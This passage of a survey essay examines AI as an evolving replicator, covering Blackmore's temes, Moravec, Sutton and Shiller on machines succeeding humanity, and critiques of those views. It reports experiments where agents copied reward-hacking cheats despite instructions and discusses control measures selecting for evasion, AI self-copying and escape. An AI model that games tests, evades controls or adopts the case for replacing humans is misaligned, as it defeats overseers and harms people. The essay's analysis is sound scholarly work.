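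The second stage has hardly begun. In 2025 researchers in Illinois described a temporary pacemaker 3.5 millimetres long, which they had tested in animals and donated human hearts. It is smaller than a grain of rice but still large enough to hold about ten billion bacteria. Genetic medicine has moved faster. In late 2023 regulators began approving a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors edit a patient's own blood stem cells. The treatment changes the body from within its cells, as Carvalko expected, but it involves no computer and the patient's children do not inherit the change.

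Carvalko's warnings about dependence have come true sooner than his forecasts about enhancement. The Californian company Second Sight made a retinal implant, the Argus II, that gave blind people limited vision through a camera mounted on glasses. It cost about $150,000, coincidentally the same as Adam's upgrade. More than 350 people had the implant when the company began to abandon it in 2019, two years after Carvalko's story appeared online. The next year Second Sight laid off most of its staff. Patients whose implants failed could no longer count on repairs, and some had to choose between having a dead device surgically removed and leaving it in the eye.

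## Susan Blackmore's third replicator: machines that copy information

Susan Blackmore expects humans to lose their leading place to a network of machines that copies, varies and selects information, and she thinks it makes no difference whether those machines are conscious. Carvalko adapted his "techno-memes" from her work, but he, Vinge and Kurzweil write mainly about beings, such as enhanced people or machines that think better than people do, rather than about information.

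### Genes, memes and temes

Blackmore first presented the idea in a 2008 lecture. Her fullest account, Blackmore (2010), in *Temes*, begins with genes, which she treats as the first replicator. Genes build plants and animals, and one species of ape began to imitate. Its members copied ways of lighting fires, making tools and dressing, which were early memes. Some birds, apes and whales imitate too, but Blackmore thinks only humans do it so widely. Good imitators had an advantage, so memes changed human genes. She attributes our large brains, which use a lot of energy, to this process.

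In Blackmore's account, a replicator builds something that then starts copying another kind of information. Genes built brains, and brains copy memes. People then built computers, which she argues are beginning to copy a third replicator. She named it the teme, short for "technological meme", but now spells it "treme" on her page about the idea, *Tremes*.

Blackmore defined a teme as "information copied, varied and selected by machine" in a 2010 reply to readers on the National Humanities Center website. People do not count as machines in this definition, although she elsewhere calls them "meme machines". Machines must do all three, so a printed book is not a teme. A printing press copies it, but people write it and decide whether to reprint it.

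In 2010 Blackmore conceded that people still did most of the varying and selecting. When a reader described following links from one web page to another, she replied that he was still choosing the information, and that the crucial step would come when artificial systems searched "for their own purposes". Her definition does not require purposes. Genes have none and still evolve, so it is fairer to judge her theory by the definition.

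### Three examples

A photocopied page fails the test because people select which pages get copied. The machine does the copying and even adds some variation, because each copy is slightly fainter than its original and a copy of a copy inherits the blur. But a cartoon spreads through an office because people find it funny and copy it again, so it is still a meme, spread with a machine's help.

A recommendation system, such as the one that picks the next video on a website, comes closer. Computers store and send the files, and software selects which ones to show, but people still make many of the videos. Advertising fits Blackmore's argument better. The Royal Society of Victoria's *Memes and Tremes* reports that she now considers her conditions met, and mentions software at Amazon and Google that varies and selects advertisements for each user. Such a program might combine several headlines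 and pictures, try the combinations on a few thousand people and keep the ones that draw the most clicks. Software then does the copying, varying and selecting, although the selection depends on people's clicks.

It is unclear whether that counts as selection by machine, and the problem is with the test itself. Natural selection doesn't need anyone to do the selecting. Hawks catch the slower mice, and the mice evolve. Advertisements can evolve in the same way if people click on some and ignore others. Evolution therefore doesn't require machines to do the selecting, but whoever or whatever does it determines what the information must be good at. Advertisements that depend on clicks must keep attracting people, but if programs also did the buying, the advertisements would only have to attract programs.

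AI agents that reuse one another's work fit the definition best. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, shared their findings and built on the promising ones. They had a solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours putting it into a form that a computer could check. During those few days, machines did the copying, the varying and most of the selecting. But people had set the goal, and the agents had no reason to continue once they reached it.

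### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

Researchers can measure how readily agents copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, as if an addition program had to return 5 for 2 + 2. Correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade working around the tests and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer whenever the test required it.

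Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, where code that passed the tests was marked as accepted. The table compares agents that had seen a cheat with similar agents that had not.

| Situation | After seeing a cheat | Without seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem, cheat labelled accepted | 94% | 4% |
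| Network of 256 agents, no labels | 44% | 2% |
| New problem in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New problem, fresh agent with the first agent's notes | 39% | 32% |

In the networks, each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

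These results bear mainly on inheritance, one of Lewontin's three conditions. A feature of one agent's code reappears in another's, and because Vaid controlled what the agents saw, seeing the cheat must have caused much of the resemblance. But agents can also write similar code because they have read the same instructions. In one comparison, 30 of 68 lone agents with no cheat to copy cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

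The inheritance was also short-lived. It nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, never changed.

The experiments did little to test differences in reproduction. Vaid decided how many agents ran and whose code they saw, so a cheating agent gained no extra successors. Some cheats may spread better than others, since agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases and cheats written by the experimenters in 11 of 84. Nobody followed rival cheats over many rounds to see whether the better spreaders took over. The agents' code varied, but the study does not show whether small changes were passed on and accumulated.

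One result suggests that selection by machine may be hard to enforce. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The rejection label discouraged copying, but agents could still read the method. Outside the laboratory, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents in a similar way, though how strongly is unclear.

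### Hendrycks on competition and selfishness

If AI systems do evolve, the next question is what evolution will favour. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a grim answer. Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, is concerned with whole AI systems, where Blackmore is concerned with pieces of information. In outline, he argues:

1. AI systems vary, because companies and users adapt them to different tasks.
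2. New systems resemble earlier ones, because developers copy what worked.
3. Some systems spread more than others, because companies and armies that want to beat their rivals adopt the most effective ones.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

If one company tells its agent never to break the law and a rival tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will tend to earn more money. Customers switch to it, other companies copy it, and scruples become rarer, although few people wanted that. Hendrycks adds that AI generations could be so short that millions or billions fit into a human lifetime. He accepts that evolution can produce cooperation, for example among relatives or between partners who return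 favours, but expects those mechanisms to fail between AI systems and people.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" broadly to describe any trait that expands AI systems' influence at humans' expense. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable model has behaved selfishly, even if it has no interest in its own survival. The broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because many ordinary products would count as selfish.

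Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for drawing extreme conclusions from a series of verbal arguments. It called for a formal model, since evolutionary biology and economics use many of them.

### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders produced many gentle and obedient dogs, partly by killing those that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Evolution reliably produces selfish animals when selection is blind, meaning that nobody chooses which traits to keep. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses the broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then draws conclusions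 that hold only for blind selection.

A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI systems are more domesticated than house cats, most of which choose their own mates. People decided which models to build and release, so GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich also point out that competition can make a technology safer if customers and regulators care about safety, as it did with aircraft.

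Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated machines are not necessarily safe. People have bred vicious dogs, and an army could breed lethal machines. Breeders also don't always know what they are selecting. People who wanted flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. In Hendrycks's example, the customers select for profit and get law-breaking too, without seeing it. Boudry and Friederich are right that Hendrycks's premises do not make selfishness the expected result, but domestication protects people only from faults that breeders can detect and want to remove.

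Domestication would end if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision. Blind natural selection would follow only if the copies also differed in ways that later copies inherit and that affect how many copies they make. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree that it could gravely endanger human societies. Even then, selection might not be blind, because sufficiently intelligent machines could plan their own evolution.

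### Evolution toward the wrong target

Lo and Zhao supply a formal model, and it shows how breeding can go wrong without producing selfish machines. In each generation, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which lets them reproduce. Suppose that action A succeeds in 70 per cent of generations, at random. A population that always chose A would die out the first time B was the right choice, so the population that grows fastest in the long run divides itself 70 to 30. If *p* is the chance that A succeeds and *f* is the share choosing A, the growth lost per generation is

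*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *p* at 0.7, an even split loses 0.082, which makes each generation typically about 8 per cent smaller than it could have been. A 60–40 split loses only 0.022.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways for a population to correct its behaviour after the environment changes:

- In Darwinian evolution, it waits for better-adapted individuals to become common, which can take very long if they start out rare.
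- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned.
- In agent-directed evolution, they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

If learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. But an agent tests its variants against some evaluator, which may be mistaken, as Vaid's faulty test is. Suppose the evaluator scores a 40–60 split highest. A population that began at 50–50 will then move to 40–60, and the more variants it tries, the sooner it will get there. Its score improves throughout, while its real loss rises from 8 to about 17 per cent a generation.

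### The debate about "evolvable AI"

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in the journal PNAS on "evolvable AI", by which they mean systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They warn of a new "major transition", the subject of Rainey and Hochberg's theory. Like Boudry and Friederich, they distinguish evolution under human control (the "breeder" scenario) from evolution in an open environment (the "ecosystem" scenario).

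They find the comparison with farm animals much less reassuring, however. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises their argument that breeders have selected animals for traits that do not help them escape, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than human players without becoming harder to control. But skill at chess is useless for anything else, whereas a coding agent that is good at finding security flaws already has an ability it would need to escape. Boudry's reply works better as a reminder that the ability to escape does not give a machine any tendency to do so.

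Müller and his co-authors also argue that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose one self-copying program in a thousand has a change that lets 10 per cent of its kind survive each clean-up, while only 1 per cent of the others survive. If all survivors multiply at the same rate, the resistant kind makes up about 1 per cent of the programs after one clean-up, 9 per cent after two and half after three. Boudry accepts this, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

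They disagree most about how close such evolution is. In an older system called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. People set no goal for the programs, and parasites evolved among them, but Tierra ran in a closed environment. The newer Darwin Gödel Machine consists of coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep the versions that do well. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step toward open evolution, but Boudry classes it as breeding because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents reproduce.

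Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They concede that evolution did not produce this behavior, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. They also cite signs of deception in AI systems. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that deception serves an evolved creature's interests because successful deceivers leave more copies, whereas a deployed language model gains no copies by misleading someone. This is usually true of a single answer, but less clearly true over several generations of models, because flattery could keep users loyal and their approval could influence how the developer trains the next model.

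Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot act on a distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

### Whether digital copying escapes the objections to memetics

Critics have long complained that memes have unclear boundaries and are copied loosely. Blackmore answers that some memes are distinct units and some form lineages. *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009), written by a former firm enthusiast for memes, called her article on the third replicator "handwaving".

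The complaint about loose copying does not apply to computer files, because software can copy a file exactly and check the result. By comparison, Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate in complex cells of at most about one in ten billion DNA letters per generation. But evolution needs variation, which perfect copies do not provide. For a machine to supply that variation, a program must rewrite what it copies, which makes the copying loose again. When Vaid gave lone agents a working cheat to look at, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the method spread from agent to agent but the exact code did not. Exact copying and useful variation therefore tend to come from different processes. This weakens the claim that temes are much better replicators than memes, but it does not rule out evolution, which can work with approximate inheritance.

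Files also have definite beginnings and ends, but the file may not be the unit that matters. The cheating method in Vaid's study could appear in many different files. The computer scientist Leonard Adleman (2024) thinks vague units are no great obstacle. In *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, he argues that nobody can define a gene exactly either, and biologists manage anyway. His own term for information stored in a computer, "Turene", is much broader than "teme", because it applies no matter who does the selecting. Vaid's study supports him to some extent, since it defined cheating clearly enough to count it and measure its spread.

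Digital copying does not make lineages easier to trace. Barnet (2004), in *Technical Machines and Evolution*, describes how the biologist Niles Eldredge analysed his collection of more than 500 cornets with the program he used to work out the family trees of fossils. The branches were badly tangled because makers had copied good ideas from any instrument they liked and had revived old designs. AI developers borrow just as freely, which makes it harder to say which systems descend from which. Tangled lineages don't rule out evolution, however, since bacteria also exchange genes and they certainly evolve.

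### A replicator without superintelligence or a date

The New England Skeptical Society (2009) noticed that Blackmore and Kurzweil both expect technology to start driving its own development without direct human help. But Blackmore's theory requires much less than either version of the Singularity, because a replicator does not have to be intelligent. Müller and his co-authors use the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals without having a brain, to argue that evolving AI could be dangerous long before it matches people. Blackmore could therefore be right even if greater-than-human intelligence never arrives. Conversely, a single superintelligence that never copied itself would bring about Vinge's Singularity without any third replicator.

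Her theory also has no single turning point like 2045, because machines can take over copying, selecting and varying at different times and to different degrees, and people may stay useful throughout. In 2010 she thought people would still have to run the power stations and might end up like mitochondria, which were once free-living organisms and now supply energy inside our cells. She also claimed that nobody can control a vast evolutionary process from inside it. But dog breeders control evolution on a smaller scale, and Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on people continuing to do this with AI.

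Blackmore's theory is hard to refute because it gives no date or threshold. She now thinks machines meet her conditions without human help, but the personalised advertisements offered as an example still depend on what people click. Better evidence would be digital information that kept spreading and adapting after everyone stopped wanting it. Computer viruses already spread this way, but Boudry and Friederich note that most do not mutate, so they change only when a person rewrites them.

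## Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton: machines as humanity's descendants

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent robots would displace humanity, a takeover similar to the one Blackmore described twenty years later in her lecture on a third replicator. Moravec welcomed this and regarded the robots as humanity's children. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training programs through trial and reward), now makes the best-known case for welcoming such a succession. Both men predict that machines will succeed humans and believe that humans should accept this, though the prediction could be right even if that belief is wrong.

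### The genetic takeover

Moravec took the term "genetic takeover" from the Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who suggested in 1966 that the first living things were clay crystals. Hazen (2005), in *Genesis*, explains how such a crystal could carry information. Clay consists of stacked sheets of atoms, and each sheet can take one of three orientations relative to its neighbour. A stack of 21 sheets could have about 3.5 billion different sequences. If the crystal grew sideways, extending every sheet, and then broke through all the sheets, both pieces would have the same sequence.

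Clay also attracts organic molecules and speeds up reactions between them. Cairns-Smith supposed that some crystals spread faster because of the molecules they gathered, and that these molecules eventually became able to copy themselves and no longer needed the clay. He compared the clay to the scaffolding that supports a stone arch until the last stone is in place.

In 1987, at the first conference on artificial life, Moravec argued that a second takeover had begun, parallel to the first. He published the talk as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (Moravec, 1989).

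| Cairns-Smith's takeover | Moravec's takeover |
|---|---|
| Clay crystals carry hereditary information | Genes carry hereditary information |
| Organic molecules gather on clay and help it spread | Culture develops in human brains and helps people survive |
| The molecules depend on clay | Culture and machines depend on people |
| The molecules start to copy themselves | Machines maintain, reproduce and improve themselves |
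| Clay loses its role in heredity | DNA finds itself "out of a job" |

The last two rows of Moravec's column are predictions. The phrase "out of a job" is from a passage of *Mind Children* that organism.earth reproduces. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the earlier stages. Learning let animals test new behaviour without growing a new body for each experiment, language let them pass on the results, and information machinery made the process faster still. Culture now rediscovers in years techniques that natural selection took millions of years to develop.

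### Where the analogy fails

It is doubtful that the clay takeover happened. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, quoted in Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, rejected the theory because nobody had convincingly shown heredity in clay. In *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis* (2007), Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues looked for heredity in another kind of crystal. They split "mother" crystals, grew "daughters" from the pieces and compared the patterns of defects. The daughters inherited their mothers' defects but also acquired so many new ones that the crystals could not have served as genes. In 2012 a team at the California Institute of Technology got crystals to copy sequences, but had built them from synthetic DNA.

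Moravec's argument does not depend on clay having been the first genetic material. Many biologists think life used RNA before DNA, which would be another case of one hereditary material replacing another. But a past example shows only that such a replacement can happen, not that culture is going through one.

The analogy also does not support the idea that machines are our children. In Cairns-Smith's theory, organic molecules developed alongside the clay and replaced it without inheriting its sequences. Likewise, Moravec's robots would inherit human culture but no human genes. He describes them both as "artificial progeny" and as "a new kind of competition", and Cairns-Smith's theory fits the second description better.

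The analogy also doesn't show that a takeover must be completed. In *Memetic Takeover*, Tyler compares today's combination of brains and computers to a horse and cart, in which neither part can do the job alone. He expects the machine part to replace the organic part, as the car replaced the horse. But people used horses and carts for thousands of years, and the comparison gives no reason to expect the present combination to end sooner.

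Finally, unlike clay, people can foresee a takeover and try to prevent it or change its course. Moravec himself wrote that humans can now guide the "watchmaker's hand" of evolution.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec wanted to know when machines would have enough computing power to match people. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot-vision programs already did some of the same work. The calculation in *After Life* has four steps:

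1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, for example whether it contains an edge or something moving, about ten times a second.
2. A computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result from a television picture.
3. The retina therefore does the work of 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or one billion, instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose 10,000 as a compromise, which gives 10 trillion (10¹³) instructions per second for the whole brain.

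Moravec estimated that the brain had 10,000 times the computing power of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time, and about a million times that of a desktop machine. The cost of computing had been falling by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years. He concluded that a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer would do so in forty, by about 2030.

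His estimate changed several times, as Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts.

| When | Basis | Brain's power, per second | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Switching in neurons and in circuits | 10¹² | About ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1980s | Retina, multiplied by 10,000 | 10¹³ | Personal computers by about 2030 |
| Late 1990s | Retina, multiplied by 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | Personal computers by about 2030 |

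The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the one from the retina to the whole brain. Scaling by number of neurons gives 10¹² calculations per second, while scaling by volume gives 10¹⁴. At the rate of progress he used in 1989, this difference moves the predicted date by about thirteen years. In the 1990s he could keep his date of 2030 only because the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

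He also assumed that a computer need not imitate individual neurons. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, notes that his total comes to only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, probably too few to simulate one. His estimate is for efficient programs that do the work of groups of a thousand neurons. Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, cites a projection by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating the brain's network of firing neurons would take 10¹⁸ operations per second. This is 10,000 times Moravec's later figure, but it is for simulating a brain rather than matching what it does.

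As a check, Moravec used Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. By Moravec's measure, Deep Blue had about one-thirtieth of a human brain's power. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, one-third might have seemed plausible too.

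### The estimate against the machines of 2026

The hardware arrived roughly on time or early. By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations per second, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers costing about $6 million. The $500 PlayStation 5 games console, released in 2020, is about as fast. Nvidia's $2,000 RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in January 2025, does about 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, which meets Moravec's higher target. Graphics chips are this fast only when they can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, whereas Moravec counted general-purpose instructions. But he based his estimate on image processing, which is that kind of work.

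By 2009 Moravec had become less confident, writing that progress had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace found no evidence of a slowdown and thought recent prices were in line with Moravec's earlier forecast.

Moravec was less accurate about how machines would become intelligent. He expected robots to develop as animals had, with movement and perception first and reasoning later. He predicted that general-purpose robots would arrive in about 2000, and that by 2020 they would have internal models of the world for rehearsing their actions. Around 2030 they would acquire reasoning from conventional AI. AI systems can now prove important mathematical theorems, but a household robot that cooks, cleans bathrooms and tunes cars is still not an ordinary product. Moravec had partly foreseen this, since he also observed in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make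 computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

Enough computing power did not by itself produce a machine equal to a person. By Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in thirty years. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or some two hundred times as many, yet it could not do most people's jobs. Either brains learn far more efficiently than GPT-4 did, or Moravec's estimate is too low.

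Moravec was nonetheless right that AI needed faster computers. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed, thinking that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Today's systems also depend on better methods, but nobody could have trained them on a 1970s computer.

### Sutton's four steps to succession

Sutton drew a similar lesson from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a task. In "AI Succession", a talk he recorded in 2023 for a conference in Shanghai, he urged people to prepare for a succession from humanity to AI but not to fear it. He quoted Moravec's advice to give intelligent machines every advantage and "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

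In 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for calling succession inevitable:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

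Humanity's successor might be AI or AI-augmented humans, so Sutton's conclusion would hold even if the merger Kurzweil predicts took place. This makes the forecast easier to defend but less informative.

Patel accepted all four steps, but two are open to doubt. Governments can agree on particular limits without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A ban on advanced AI would be harder, because the benefits of breaking it might be much larger. Step 4 is true of humans and chimpanzees but much less true among humans, whose rulers are rarely the most intelligent people in their countries. Sutton himself observed that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. Intelligent machines might serve powerful people for a long time without gaining power of their own. That would postpone succession but would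 not prevent it if those people gradually left every important decision to the machines.

Sutton's forecast does not depend on today's language models, which he thinks lack the essential ability to learn from their own experience. According to an NUS News report on one of his lectures, he believes truly intelligent systems must learn this way, as an infant does when it crawls around examining toys. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He co-founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain.

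### Things that replicate and things that are designed

Sutton sees succession as the latest of four stages in the history of the universe: dust, stars, living things, which he calls replicators, and now designed things that are beginning to design others. Something is replicated, in his sense, when people can copy it without really understanding it. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. A designer who understands intelligence can change it deliberately and much faster.

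Sutton thinks future AIs may not replicate, because other AIs will design them. This contradicts Blackmore's theory of a third replicator. But a good design usually spreads by being copied, and designers often try many variations and keep the best, so the age of design might still satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

Today's AI also fits poorly into Sutton's categories of replicated and designed things. Developers design the training process, but they understand little about how the resulting model works, and they can copy it perfectly. By his definition, a language model is closer to replicated than designed. If AI reaches superhuman ability this way, machines might succeed humans before anyone gains the understanding that Sutton considers a reason for pride.

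### Machines as offspring

Moravec calls intelligent machines our "mind children" because people will have built them in their own likeness and given them human culture. They would resemble us mentally, as an adopted child can share her parents' language and values but not their genes. But Moravec's machines may end the human line, whereas parents normally live alongside their children for decades and hope for grandchildren.

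Sutton told Patel that people can choose to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or as strangers and be horrified. He found it odd that something people feel so strongly about could be a matter of choice. But if it is, calling AIs "offspring" gives no independent reason to welcome succession, because people have to decide that the machines deserve a welcome before deciding to call them family.

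Patel objected that kinship would not be enough anyway, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that people's attitudes to change depend on how they judge the present, which he considers "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer.

Sutton and Patel came closer to agreeing on how AIs should be brought up. Patel suggested giving them good values such as honesty, as parents do with children, without trying to plan their careers. When Sutton asked whether any values are universal, Patel said he did not think so, but that this does not stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton added that any change should be voluntary. He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future because "we are here first".

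Moravec proposed bringing up robots with software that would receive "success" and "trouble" signals and learn to repeat or avoid whatever came before them. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, which Sutton was already studying. If the robot also had a model of other minds, it could receive a trouble signal whenever it predicted that someone would be distressed, and it would then learn to be kind. But a robot could also avoid the signal by learning not to notice distress. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments exploited a similar flaw.

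### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller went further than Moravec or Sutton in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that people have a moral reason to bring about their own replacement even if it is not inevitable. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If we can make the lives of future generations much better at a small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
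2. We may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits we choose, so we could give them better lives than humans can have.
3. Humans and these beings would compete for the planet's limited resources.
4. We should therefore let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

The argument does not require killing anyone, because people could stop having children. But many people regard having children as one of the main purposes of their lives, so it is disputable whether giving it up would be a small loss.

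The argument supports creating artificial beings more strongly than it supports human extinction. Suppose the Earth has 100 units of resources, and each unit produces 1 unit of well-being if humans use it and 3 if machines do. If machines use everything, total well-being is 300. If humans keep 5 units of resources and machines use the other 95, the total is 290. Eliminating the last humans adds only about 3 per cent, and many people would think the survival of humanity worth more than that. Someone who cares only about total well-being must still prefer 300, so the disagreement is about whether anything else matters.

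### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts that AI may replace humanity but thinks only some AIs would be acceptable replacements. His interview series *The Trajectory*, which features Sutton in the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, asks what should count as a "worthy successor". Faggella defines this as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main conditions are that the successor be conscious and that it keep creating new abilities and forms of life.

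Faggella's term for what should grow is "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things survive and act. Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes we have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

Faggella's conditions would rule out some of the worst successors, such as an unconscious machine that filled the galaxy with copies of a single factory. But growth in ability isn't always good, since a species could gain new powers by finding better ways to enslave others. And nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. If humans had to be confident that the conditions were met before giving up control, they would have reason to delay for a very long time.

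### The case against welcoming a successor

An outcome can be likely, or even certain, without being good. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to welcome a murderer. Sutton acknowledges that succession could turn out well or badly, and he presents his four steps as a realistic account of what will happen. His case for welcoming succession must therefore rest on other grounds, such as scientific achievement and the poor state of the present world. If succession can turn out well or badly, its inevitability is a reason to work on making it turn out well.

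The wishes of people alive now also matter. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably require force or trickery. He adds that the present generation has no right to choose extinction on behalf of everyone who might live later. Humanity could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and might then choose a successor after long reflection, which would be very different from losing control in a commercial race.

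Defenders can reply that no generation has a right to control the next. Medieval Europeans would have disliked much about the modern world, but that gave them no right to prevent it. Sutton made a similar point when he asked Patel how much control one species on one planet should have. But claiming a right not to be displaced is much weaker than claiming a right to run the universe. Sutton's own condition that change should be voluntary gives considerable protection to people who refuse it.

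The successor might also have no experiences at all. It could write poetry and explore the galaxy without enjoying either, and if nobody else was left, nothing would be good or bad for anyone. Moravec thought he saw "the beginnings of awareness" in robots' internal models of the world and expected it to develop into consciousness like ours. Shiller's argument requires conscious successors, since only a conscious being can have a life that is better for it in the sense he needs, and Faggella demands consciousness explicitly. (David Roden raises a further doubt, whether humans could judge posthuman lives at all.)

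In the resource example above, full replacement would produce as much expected well-being as no replacement if machines had only a one-in-three chance of being conscious. But replacement cannot be undone, and waiting would lose little by comparison. If a successor civilisation would last a million years, spending a thousand years studying whether machines are conscious would take up 0.1 per cent of that time, provided that humans survived the wait.

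### Kulveit's account of why the idea spreads

Most of Kulveit's essay is about why people come to believe in succession, whatever its merits. He applies the idea of memes to whole ideologies and argues that they spread partly by relieving mental conflict. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, yet they are making it more powerful and want to see themselves as good. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete, or want to be on the winning side of history. The belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all these tensions by letting builders see themselves as heroes and human extinction as progress.

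In Kulveit's account, successionists build this belief from older sources, which can include contempt for human cruelty, the movement to extend moral concern to animals, the idea of AIs as children, and theories of inevitable progress. AI systems may help spread it, since chatbots that claim to be conscious and to deserve protection can win people's loyalty.

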